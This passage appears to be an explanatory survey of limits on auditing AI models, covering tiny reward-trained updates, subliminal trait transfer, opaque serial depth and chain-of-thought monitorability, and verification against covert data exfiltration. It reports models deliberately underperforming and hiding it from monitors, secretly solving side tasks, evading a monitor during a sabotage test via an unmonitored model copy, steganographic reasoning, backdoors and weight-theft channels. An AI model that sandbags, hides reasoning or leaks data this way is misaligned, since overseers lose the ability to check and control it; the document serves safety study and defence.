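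The model was trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, with a reward for each correct final answer. Training 13 numbers raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training 13 numbers to imitate written solutions instead raised accuracy only to 83%.

The gain on GSM8K may be smaller than it looks, because elsewhere the paper gives the untrained model's accuracy as 88.2%. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training only 13 numbers on competition mathematics raised the model's average score across six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

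These results may not generalise far, because the experiments cover only mathematics and Qwen models may have seen similar problems during their original training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and training fewer than five parameters hardly helped them. But within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning. If that trend continues, a broad change could fit in a smaller unexplained part as models grow.

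Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues also explain why rewards might work with so few parameters. A written solution contains many details that don't matter, and imitating it trains a model to reproduce them all. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and all of it concerns the task. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated three times, the rewards in the GSM8K experiment carried at most 90,000 bits. This limit on what the rewards could teach is more than 400 times the 208 bits that the update used.

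### Why the size of a change does not measure its effect

Thirteen numbers can't contain a method for solving competition mathematics. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer answers. Likewise, a rank-one adapter that adds one fixed vector can't store knowledge of medicine or finance. If the model gives plausible but harmful advice on both after training, that knowledge must come from the original weights.

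A chess program, for example, searches through millions of positions and picks the move with the best score. Changing one plus sign to a minus makes it search for the worst move instead. The change takes one bit to describe, but the search it redirects is as large as before. In the terms used earlier, the change selects a computation that other parts of the program carry out.

The limit on what the unexplained weights can compute by themselves therefore matters less than it seems, because a harmful goal in those weights could use abilities in the part of the model that an auditor has already explained. A model that can plan a software project for its user already has much of what it needs to plan against the user. An auditor who understood the planning perfectly would still need to know what determines the goal it is used for.

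To rule out a 208-bit change by counting alone, an auditor could leave at most 12 of the model's 7.6 billion 16-bit parameters unexplained. Even this understates the difficulty, because the 13 trained numbers slightly change the entries of all 196 matrices instead of being stored as 13 separate weights in the finished model. If an explanation described every matrix to within 1%, the whole change might fall within that error.

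A ceiling on capacity is more useful against a goal that needs information the model lacks. For example, 13 parameters in a 16-bit format can't store a new 1,000-word set of instructions, though they could store a password. Searching the weights for a planted change may also fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain planted behaviours.

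### A skill learned from noise

Training can also build a skill into a model's weights from data that look meaningless. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher network on images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student network with the same starting weights to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs, using only random noise as input.

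The student classified 54% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance, even though its digit outputs received no training. Cloud and colleagues had already proved that when a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Chauhan and Shah wanted to know where in the network this happens and what limits it.

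Chauhan and Shah froze one layer of the student at a time. Freezing the input layer reduced accuracy from 42% to 15%, while freezing the output layer reduced it only to 38%, which is within the noise. The student therefore does most of the relevant learning in its input layer. The output layer matters because it is almost identical in the two networks. To match the teacher's auxiliary outputs through these shared weights, the student has to develop similar internal activations, which its untrained digit outputs can then use. In an experiment with different random seeds, and so a different starting accuracy, giving the student's whole output layer new random weights reduced accuracy from 64% to chance.

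The amount of information in the auxiliary outputs did not determine how much the student learned. A single teacher's auxiliary outputs contained about 1.84 bits about which digit an image showed, and so did the average over five teachers with different starting weights. But a student trained on one teacher's outputs reached 64% accuracy, while one trained on the average reached only 20%. The effect also vanished when a single teacher trained with a high learning rate and moved too far from the shared starting point, although that teacher was still 95% accurate.

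Chauhan and Shah conclude that the student can use the information only if its internal activations line up with the teacher's, and the experiments support this. But the 1.84 bits describe the teacher's outputs on real digits, which were not in the student's training data, so they are not the capacity of the training channel. The student was trained on three numbers for each of 300,000 noise images, which is far more than 1.84 bits.

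The student's accuracy also rose with the number of auxiliary outputs, then levelled off at about 92.6% once there were about half as many of them as neurons in a hidden layer. This fits the idea that the output weights limit how many independent directions the student can match. Language models have many more outputs than hidden dimensions, so they might be past this limit, but Chauhan and Shah warn that a small digit classifier is weak evidence about transformers.

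In these networks, a developer could block the effect by giving the student different starting weights, but that may not work for language models. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested a hidden trait that passed from one language model to another through the arrangement of their output tokens' vectors. Separately trained models tend to end up with similar arrangements, and students from a different base model picked up the trait at least as strongly as students that shared the teacher's starting weights. The trait also passed to a student that had a different architecture and shared only its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) with the teacher.

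## Limits on the length of unseen reasoning

An auditor can count bits to bound how much information a network can store or pass on, but learns little from this about how long the network can reason. The architecture sets a separate limit on the length of reasoning, which the auditor can calculate without explaining anything inside the network.

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never from a late layer back to an early one. To use a result from its last layer as an input to its first, the model has to write a token and read it back. So if a task takes more consecutive steps than one pass through the layers provides, the model has to work through it in the chain of thought, where a monitor can read it.

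### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantified this argument using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory that gives the length of the longest path from an input to an output. They chose it over counting layers because it is often unclear what should count as a layer. Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

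Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The four neurons work in parallel, so this takes 2 steps.
2. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4 steps.
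3. The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3 steps.

The depth is at most $2+4+3=9$. If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons instead of four, the network would have about 44,000 times as many weights, but the depth would rise only to 25, because each of the two sums would take ten steps instead of two.

Formally, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and is not absurdly large. Without the size limit, almost any network would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table could store an answer for every possible input. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the depth, and the model's own code describes one such circuit.

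To get the opaque serial depth, the auditor marks the points that people can read and finds the longest path that does not pass through one. In an ordinary language model the tokens are readable, so the longest path is a single pass from the existing text to the next token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
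|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the last 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole context of 32,768 tokens and take 181 steps each. Reading the input and producing the output add 48 more. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 steps.

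These bounds hold for every prompt and for any weights that training might produce. Neither loss recovered nor the description of an activation provides a guarantee this general. However, the bounds limit the number of arithmetic steps in a chain, and it takes many of these to do what a person would call one step of reasoning. Nobody knows how many a harmful plan would need.

Complexity theory gives some reason to think the length matters. Most theorists believe that certain problems need a long chain of steps however much work a computer does in parallel. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions when their results are partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. But the theory describes how the required depth grows as problems get larger,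 so an auditor can't use it to determine whether 4,490 steps are enough for a particular plan.

### Which text counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points the auditor marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use the text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training pushed the text to resemble human writing. Both checks require judgement, and the first can be done only once the model exists.

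Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more specific rule that a developer can apply before training starts. Their version comes from Redwood Research, and it counts a model's output as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce the output by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images as well as text.
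- The output contains only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with assigned meanings.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could build a model that reasons in vectors, then use a natural language autoencoder to turn each vector into paragraphs of English and back. If the paragraphs preserved nearly everything in the vectors, the model would appear to reason in English while still reasoning in vectors.

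Ordinary reinforcement learning does not break any of the conditions, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible, so text that nobody can understand may count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because a developer can't know before training how legible the text will be, and they want a number that can help the developer decide whether to train the model.

Under another set of rules, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, as long as its output is one 32-bit number and the whole circuit has no more than $10^{26}$ gates. Gemma's activations are 16-bit numbers, so two fit into one 32-bit number, which saves a step in many of the sums. A gate can also do several simple operations at once, and some of the rescaling can run alongside other work. With these shortcuts, a layer of Gemma 3 1B takes 73 or 79 steps instead of 169 or 181, and the bound for the whole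 model falls from 4,490 steps to 1,954.

Both calculations are for the same model, so comparing figures from different methods is not very informative. Sheffield and colleagues therefore advise developers with secret architectures to report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way.

For a standard transformer, their measure is roughly

$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right),$$

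where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream and $S$ is the number of tokens in the context. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 dimensions and a context of about a million tokens has a depth of $60\,(52+20+17)=5{,}340$. Doubling the number of dimensions would add less than 5%, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth.

No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If developers follow standard scaling laws and increase that number with the square root of training compute, depth grows with the eighth root of compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by a factor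 of $5^{1/8}\approx1.22$ a year and double every three to four years. This projection assumes that developers keep building ordinary transformers.

### Architectures that break the limit

The limit disappears if a model can pass its results back to its early layers without writing them down. In one kind of latent reasoning, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. Each repetition adds the depth of a full pass. If the 60-layer model above took 1,000 such steps before answering, its depth would be 5.34 million, more than 300 times that of the deepest open model. Writing ordinary text at the same time would not lower this figure, because the path through the vectors would remain.

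Other designs fall in between:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Agents that think, remember and talk to each other in text | The depth of one pass |
| A looped transformer, which runs its layers $k$ times for each token | $k$ times the depth of one pass |
| Latent reasoning for $n$ steps | $n$ times the depth of one pass |
| A memory of stored activations that the model can read and rewrite | No fixed limit |

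Some recurrent designs are shallower than they look. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, passes a hidden state from each token to the next, but an equivalent parallel calculation adds far fewer steps to the longest chain than one per token. Depth depends on what a network computes, not on how its developer runs it, so Mamba models are only moderately deeper than transformers of similar size.

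### A model that revises its text in parallel

Google's DiffusionGemma shows that the length of a model's unseen reasoning can depend heavily on whether people can read its intermediate states. The model writes a block of text by starting from random tokens and revising them all together, up to 48 times. Between revisions, it keeps the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes the tokens it is considering there, weighted by their probabilities.

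*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's depth with DeepMind's automated tool, which tends to give somewhat higher figures than a calculation by hand. The ordinary Gemma 4 model with the same underlying architecture has a calculated depth of 21,235. DiffusionGemma's is 608,016 (28.6 times as deep) if nobody can read the vectors, and 23,571 (1.1 times as deep) if people can.

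These two figures fit a depth of 11,136 steps plus 12,435 for each revision. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so its depth in normal use would be about 160,000 to 210,000 steps if the vectors are unreadable.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether people could read the vectors. In each mixture, they kept the probabilities of tokens at 3% or higher and spread the remaining probability evenly over all other tokens. The model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests did not fall. They then compared the tokens that met this threshold with the final text on 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched, or resembled in meaning, a token within ten places in the final text. The vectors therefore seem to hold mostly guesses about the final text.

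This evidence has the same weakness as other averages. It does not account for up to 15% of the early tokens, and an unchanged test score does not rule out a rare use of whatever the experimenters removed. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on details of DiffusionGemma's design, and that extensive reinforcement learning could make similar models harder to interpret. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep because its vectors did not start out as human material. They expect interpreting such vectors to work less well on larger models.

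In one experiment, DiffusionGemma was asked to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms and then replaced it with "Gold". This step was visible in the earlier revisions, but someone who saw only the finished answer would miss it.

DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of whether a second model could tell from its text what had influenced an answer. However, the longer answers in these tests took many blocks, and DiffusionGemma passes finished blocks forward as ordinary text, so the tests may reveal little about reasoning within a single block.

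The depth figures are also rough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. The one they tested had a depth of 4,096 by the automated tool, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48. In Gemma 4, however, the mixture-of-experts version is deeper, with a depth of 21,235 compared with 13,750 for the larger ordinary version.

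### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That week, according to Fortune (2026), the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, running some layers more than once before writing a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes the reply of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of Astra's computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Fortune also reported that he and several colleagues criticised The Information for causing undue alarm among safety researchers and said that OpenAI had limited how much looping the model used.

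A factor of two may still be a large change. Open models hardly got deeper in the years after GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's may not have either. If OpenAI's earlier models were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep as them, or about three to six years of growth at the rate projected above. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, so building a larger model could have the same effect. The depth measure is consistent with this, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same figure as running 120 layers once.

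OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought gives monitors less information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. It can also do much more without writing. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how long a person would need to solve the mathematics problems that each model can solve in a single pass. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

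It is unclear how much of this is due to depth. Astra also gained more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause this. It also found that this control increased along with ability without a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is compatible with depth being a significant cause of the decline in monitorability. Whatever the cause, a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can solve problems more than eight times as long as its predecessor could, so small differences in depth are probably a poor guide to ability.

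Two of OpenAI's tests nevertheless gave results that fit the argument from depth. In the first, Astra had to secretly solve a mathematics problem while working on a programming task, and hide the answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see all its writing and actions caught it every time. OpenAI had told the monitor to look for unrelated mathematics, which made detection easier.

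In the second test, OpenAI told the models to deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Giving a wrong answer takes little reasoning once a model can identify the right one, so Astra could do it without writing anything incriminating.

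### When written tokens hide the reasoning

Both versions of the measure assume that a written token interrupts hidden reasoning. This assumption fails if the model hides intermediate results in innocent-looking text. Suppose the 60-layer model did this in each of 1,000 tokens. The longest hidden chain would then run through all of them, and its length would again be 5.34 million instead of 5,340. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can hide messages in text undetectably, and expect that developers could eventually train one to do so.

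OpenAI found no sign that Astra reasons in this way, but Astra can write a chain of thought that is irrelevant to the question. When OpenAI told it to think about anything else while answering a factual question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. A single pass was presumably enough to find the answer, so the text about the desk did not have to contain any reasoning. When chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about what to write in them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5.

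### Parallel work and trivial loops

Opaque serial depth limits how long a chain of unseen steps can be, but not how much work can happen in parallel, and for some tasks parallel work can replace a long chain. Suppose a network has to decide whether a route connects two towns on a map of 1,000 towns. Following one road at a time could take 999 steps. The network could instead find every pair of towns connected by at most two roads, combine these to find every pair connected by at most four, and keep doubling the limit. After ten rounds, it would have found every connected pair.

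*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve problems of this kind if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which fixed-depth transformers can't do under standard conjectures. A modest increase in depth could therefore matter a great deal, and a task that looks as if it needs a thousand steps may need only a few dozen. This means an auditor can't find the minimum depth for a harmful plan by counting the steps a person would take.

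Sheffield and colleagues propose a companion measure, the maximum number of arithmetic operations in an opaque system. An opaque system is one or more models that exchange information without any readable text in between. For example, if 1,000 agents work together and communicate in text, each is a separate opaque system. If they exchange activations instead, they form a single system with about 1,000 times as many operations, though the longest chain may not be much longer.

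The companion measure, the number of operations, has the opposite weakness because it misses differences in chain length. An ordinary model reading a long text already performs an enormous number of operations, and a latent-reasoning model of the same size performs about as many, even though its chain is much longer. The number of operations also rises in proportion to model size, so it would grow quickly even if architectures stayed the same. The measure would mainly help identify sudden jumps, such as a switch from agents that share text to agents that share activations.

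Depth can also be high because of computation unrelated to reasoning. In each of its 61 layers, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small set of numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. But the procedure takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Ignoring the procedure shortens the longest path by only 25%, presumably because another long path remains.

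Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a developer could easily justify leaving out such a loop, or that a better measure might give less weight to steps that involve little computation. Kimi-K3, another open model, is a harder case. It is unusually deep because some of its layers pass a hidden state from token to token. They find this somewhat concerning, though less so than if the same depth came from extra layers. If developers can argue for exceptions one at a time, the number becomes less useful as a fixed limit. These errors are still small compared with the thousandfold increases that latent reasoning could bring.

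### What models can do without writing

An auditor could measure how well models perform when they can't write out any reasoning, without analysing the architecture. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) did this with tasks ranging from competition mathematics and chess puzzles to spotting sabotage, and compared the models' success rates with the time that people need for each task. A model's time horizon is the human task time at which its fitted success rate drops to 50%. For GPT-5.5 it was about 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

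Astra is too capable for these tasks to give a reliable figure. It scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and estimates of its horizon range from about 9 minutes to 2.5 hours depending on how the calculation treats those ten. One of them required up to ten lookups in a row, each using the result of the one before. Astra made no mistakes on it, whereas GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Yet Astra solved only 15% of the problems in a set of KenKen number puzzles. A single horizon obscures these large differences between tasks, so an auditor would need to know which tasks planning resembles.

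These measurements are easier to interpret than a count of arithmetic steps, but they are not upper bounds. A model might do better with different prompts or extra training, and might do badly on purpose. Sheffield and colleagues add that there is no standard way to bring out a model's full ability. Too little training could leave an ability hidden, while too much could teach the model a new one. They recommend tracking both ability and depth, because only depth is known before a model is trained.

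They hope that many of the most dangerous actions, such as starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, require a lot of serial reasoning. This may be true for a model that has to invent the plan, but carrying out a plan supplied by its prompt or training takes less reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra received step-by-step instructions for sabotaging a copy of the company's systems. In one case it sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model, described this as a limited test, and got past a monitor that could see both its actions and its chain of thought. Astra was also better at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought when it had instructions than when it didn't.

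Developers already rely on limits to what their models can do unobserved. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review adds no new measurement of what the models can do covertly. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

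A claim like Anthropic's is reassuring only while the capabilities stay limited. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument has weaknesses, including that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI's models made such a jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in the mathematics problems they could solve in a single pass.

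## Checking outputs against a trusted recomputation

A limit on the information that leaves a data centre can hold no matter how capable the models inside become. Researchers studying how rival countries could verify an agreement on AI have proposed such limits. Their work applies covert-channel accounting to neural networks more directly than any of the methods described so far. Suppose two countries agree to keep running their existing models but not to train stronger ones. Each will want evidence that the other isn't secretly training a model and hiding the training traffic among ordinary answers to users.

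*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to collect this evidence. The owner of the data centre is the prover, and the other side is the verifier. All traffic to and from the prover's computers passes through a device the verifier controls. The device can't read the encrypted traffic, but it records a cryptographic commitment to each message, a short code that stops the prover from substituting a different message later. From time to time, the verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a computation the agreement allows, such as running an approved model on the recorded inputs, predicts that output well. Any part of the output that the computation fails to predict counts as unexplained, because that part might be carrying results out of a secret workload.

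Neither side wants to reveal its secrets during the check. The prover could recompute the output inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could recompute it inside an enclosure that the prover controls. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it. These proofs are still very slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a related design in which both sides supply hardware they trust and cross-check the results.

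### Counting the unexplained bits

Let $q(y_t)$ be the probability that the recomputation gives to the token $y_t$, given everything before it. The unexplained information in a message is

$$I = \sum_t \log_2\frac{1}{q(y_t)} = -\sum_t \log_2 q(y_t)$$

bits. A token that the recomputation considers certain adds nothing, and one that it gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten bits.

This sum limits what a sender can hide. Suppose the verifier rejects any message with more than $b$ unexplained bits. Every accepted message then has a probability of at least $2^{-b}$. Since the probabilities of all messages add up to 1, at most $2^b$ messages can pass, and choosing among $2^b$ messages conveys at most $b$ bits. The argument covers every possible code. It also holds if the recomputation predicts badly, although the verifier would then reject more honest messages.

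The count depends heavily on whether the verifier knows the random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers. Suppose a model completes "My favourite pet is a" and gives "dog" a probability of 50%, "cat" 25% and "rabbit" 25%. In one common method, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, then writes "dog" if the number is below 0.5, "cat" if it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and "rabbit" otherwise.

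If the verifier doesn't know the seed, the word "cat" has $\log_2 4 = 2$ unexplained bits. Someone who controls the server could use such bits to send a secret file, writing "dog" for 0, "cat" for 10 and "rabbit" for 11. If the file is encrypted, its bits look random, so the three words appear as often as they should and no statistical test can detect the message.

If the verifier knows the seed and the number is 0.6, the only correct word is "cat", so an exact recomputation leaves zero bits unexplained. A slightly inexact one might give "cat" a probability of 99%, which leaves 0.014 bits unexplained if the output is "cat" and at least 6.6 if it is any other word. But if the number is 0.7499, a rounding error could change "cat" to "rabbit", and the verifier might have to treat both as equally likely, which leaves one bit unexplained.

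The prover must not be free to choose the seed. Otherwise it could try 1,024 seeds for each answer and send the answer that happened to encode the next ten bits of its file, and every token would still match the recomputation.

These small amounts add up over a day. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. It handles about 2 trillion tokens a day, and an average request has 5,400 tokens in the prompt and 600 in the answer, so the answers come to about 200 billion tokens. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the average surprise of a token without the seed was 0.27 to 0.51 in natural-log units, or 0.39 to 0.74 bits. For a service of OpenRouter's size, this gives roughly the following totals:

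| What the verifier can do | Unexplained bits per token | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing (vocabulary of 131,000 tokens) | 17 | 425 GB |
| Recompute without the seed | 0.39–0.74 | 10–18 GB |
| Recompute with the seed, but 2% of tokens could be either of two | 0.02 | 0.5 GB |
| Recompute exactly with the seed | 0 | 0 |

The second row comes from ordinary conversations with fairly small models. A sender who also controlled the prompts could ask for less predictable text, such as lists of random words, and hide much more in it.

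### Why recomputation is not exact

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into pieces in a way that depends on the type of GPU, the software and the number of requests it is handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

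In one experiment, three models answered 2,000 prompts, and the answers were then recomputed with the same seed. For the two models with 8 billion parameters, about 99% of tokens matched even when the GPUs or software differed. For a model with 30 billion parameters, almost 100% matched on an identical setup, 97% with a different type of GPU and 95% with different software. With the wrong seed, 76–85% of tokens still matched, because many tokens are nearly certain to be chosen whatever the random number is.

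*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses these small mismatches to limit theft of a model's weights. In its scenario, an attacker has taken over the servers that run the model and hides the weights in the model's answers. Anthropic already limits uploads to slow such theft, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that a developer can't easily restrict the answers themselves, which can amount to around a terabyte of tokens a day.

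Their verifier estimates how likely each token is, given the seed and normal rounding errors, and accepts tokens above a threshold. If it would accept four tokens at some position, the attacker can send at most two bits there. Adding these amounts over all positions gives a worst-case limit on what the attacker can send. For the 30-billion-parameter model, this limit was less than 0.5% of what the attacker could send without the verifier, with fewer than 1% false alarms. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

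Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding leaves about 2% of tokens undetermined, and the third row of the table is based on this estimate. They warn that an attacker might find prompts or settings that make such tokens more common, so 2% is not an upper bound.

Whether a leak of this size matters depends on what the verifier wants to prevent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that existing prototypes leak about 1% of traffic, so a server rack limited to 100 kilobytes per second could send out one kilobyte per second of hidden data. This limit might not stop reinforcement learning, because a developer could generate a model's attempts at its tasks on monitored computers, send out the best 1% and train on them in a small secret data centre. The article therefore argues for a leak below 0.01%, and a 0.5% limit also fails to meet that standard.

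### Reproducing every bit

The rounding errors are mostly predictable. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran unmodified software on several types of GPU. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the GPU type, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and number of simultaneous requests were the same. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most modern software avoids this.

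Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of GPU round numbers. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The prover would have to record its setup and the number of simultaneous requests at each step, which adds almost no work. Karvonen and colleagues had expected verifiers to keep needing statistical tests because real services use such varied hardware and software, and verifiers without these records still do. Cankaya tested the program only on running models, not training them, and only on models that use all their weights for every token.

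Even with exact recomputation, the verifier checks only a sample. If it checks 3,200 answers a day and the prover has falsified 0.1% of all answers, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one false answer that day. A service of OpenRouter's size gives about 333 million answers a day. A prover who falsified only 0.001% of them, about 3,300, could send out 4 megabytes a day with a 3% daily chance of getting caught, and could expect to last about a month. The table's limit of zero therefore applies only to the answers that the verifier checks. For the rest, the scheme relies on deterring what researchers call a covert adversary, one that cheats only when the risk of detection is low.

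### Paths around the cable

These figures exclude information that leaves by other routes. The prover could vary the timing of messages or hide data in their network headers, and recomputing the text would not reveal either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that removes such signals before the traffic leaves the building.

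Signals can also leave a server rack without using the network cable, and MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these physical routes. In published experiments, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, and purpose-built devices sent 17 million bits per second through 6 centimetres of steel as ultrasound. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

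The survey limits these routes with the Shannon–Hartley theorem,

$$C = B\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and $S$ and $N$ are the power of the signal and the noise. This is the formula used earlier for the error term of a sparse autoencoder, applied to a channel that can carry $2B$ independent numbers per second. The verifier can lower $C$ by shielding the equipment, which weakens the signal, and by adding noise that the prover can't predict.

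Limiting a radio channel with a bandwidth of one billion hertz to 1,000 bits per second requires $S/N \le 2^{0.000001}-1 \approx 7\times10^{-7}$, so the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. An enclosure around a server rack would weaken them less, because it needs openings for air, water and cables.

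Power cables are harder to block because a filter has to let the low frequencies of the power supply through. If the filter passes a 10,000-hertz band and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable can carry 10,000 bits per second, and the 64 cables of a group of eight racks can carry 640,000. MIRI proposes adding noise to the cables and subtracting it from the verifier's sensor readings, so that the verifier can look for signals hidden by the noise. The added noise might reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable, which is still around a kilobit per second or more across all 64.

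MIRI expects total leakage to stay in the single-digit kilobits per second with all its defences in place, and expects those defences to cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored computers. Five kilobits per second is 50 times the rate classed as high in the Orange Book, but it is slow enough that copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters would take more than three years. Leaking a password would still take only a fraction of a second.

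The estimate comes from three weeks of research, not from a working system. It assumes guards, unannounced inspections in which experts take some of the equipment apart, and a prover who wants to avoid getting caught. Like the older covert-channel evaluations, it depends on a complete list of routes. MIRI acknowledges that completeness is a strong claim and asks readers to look for gaps.

### What a perfect match leaves open

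The accounting works here because the verifier can rerun the declared model to get a complete reference for what the computers should have done, and nobody has to understand the model to do this. The boundary is also physical, so the verifier knows exactly where information leaves and can put a device there.

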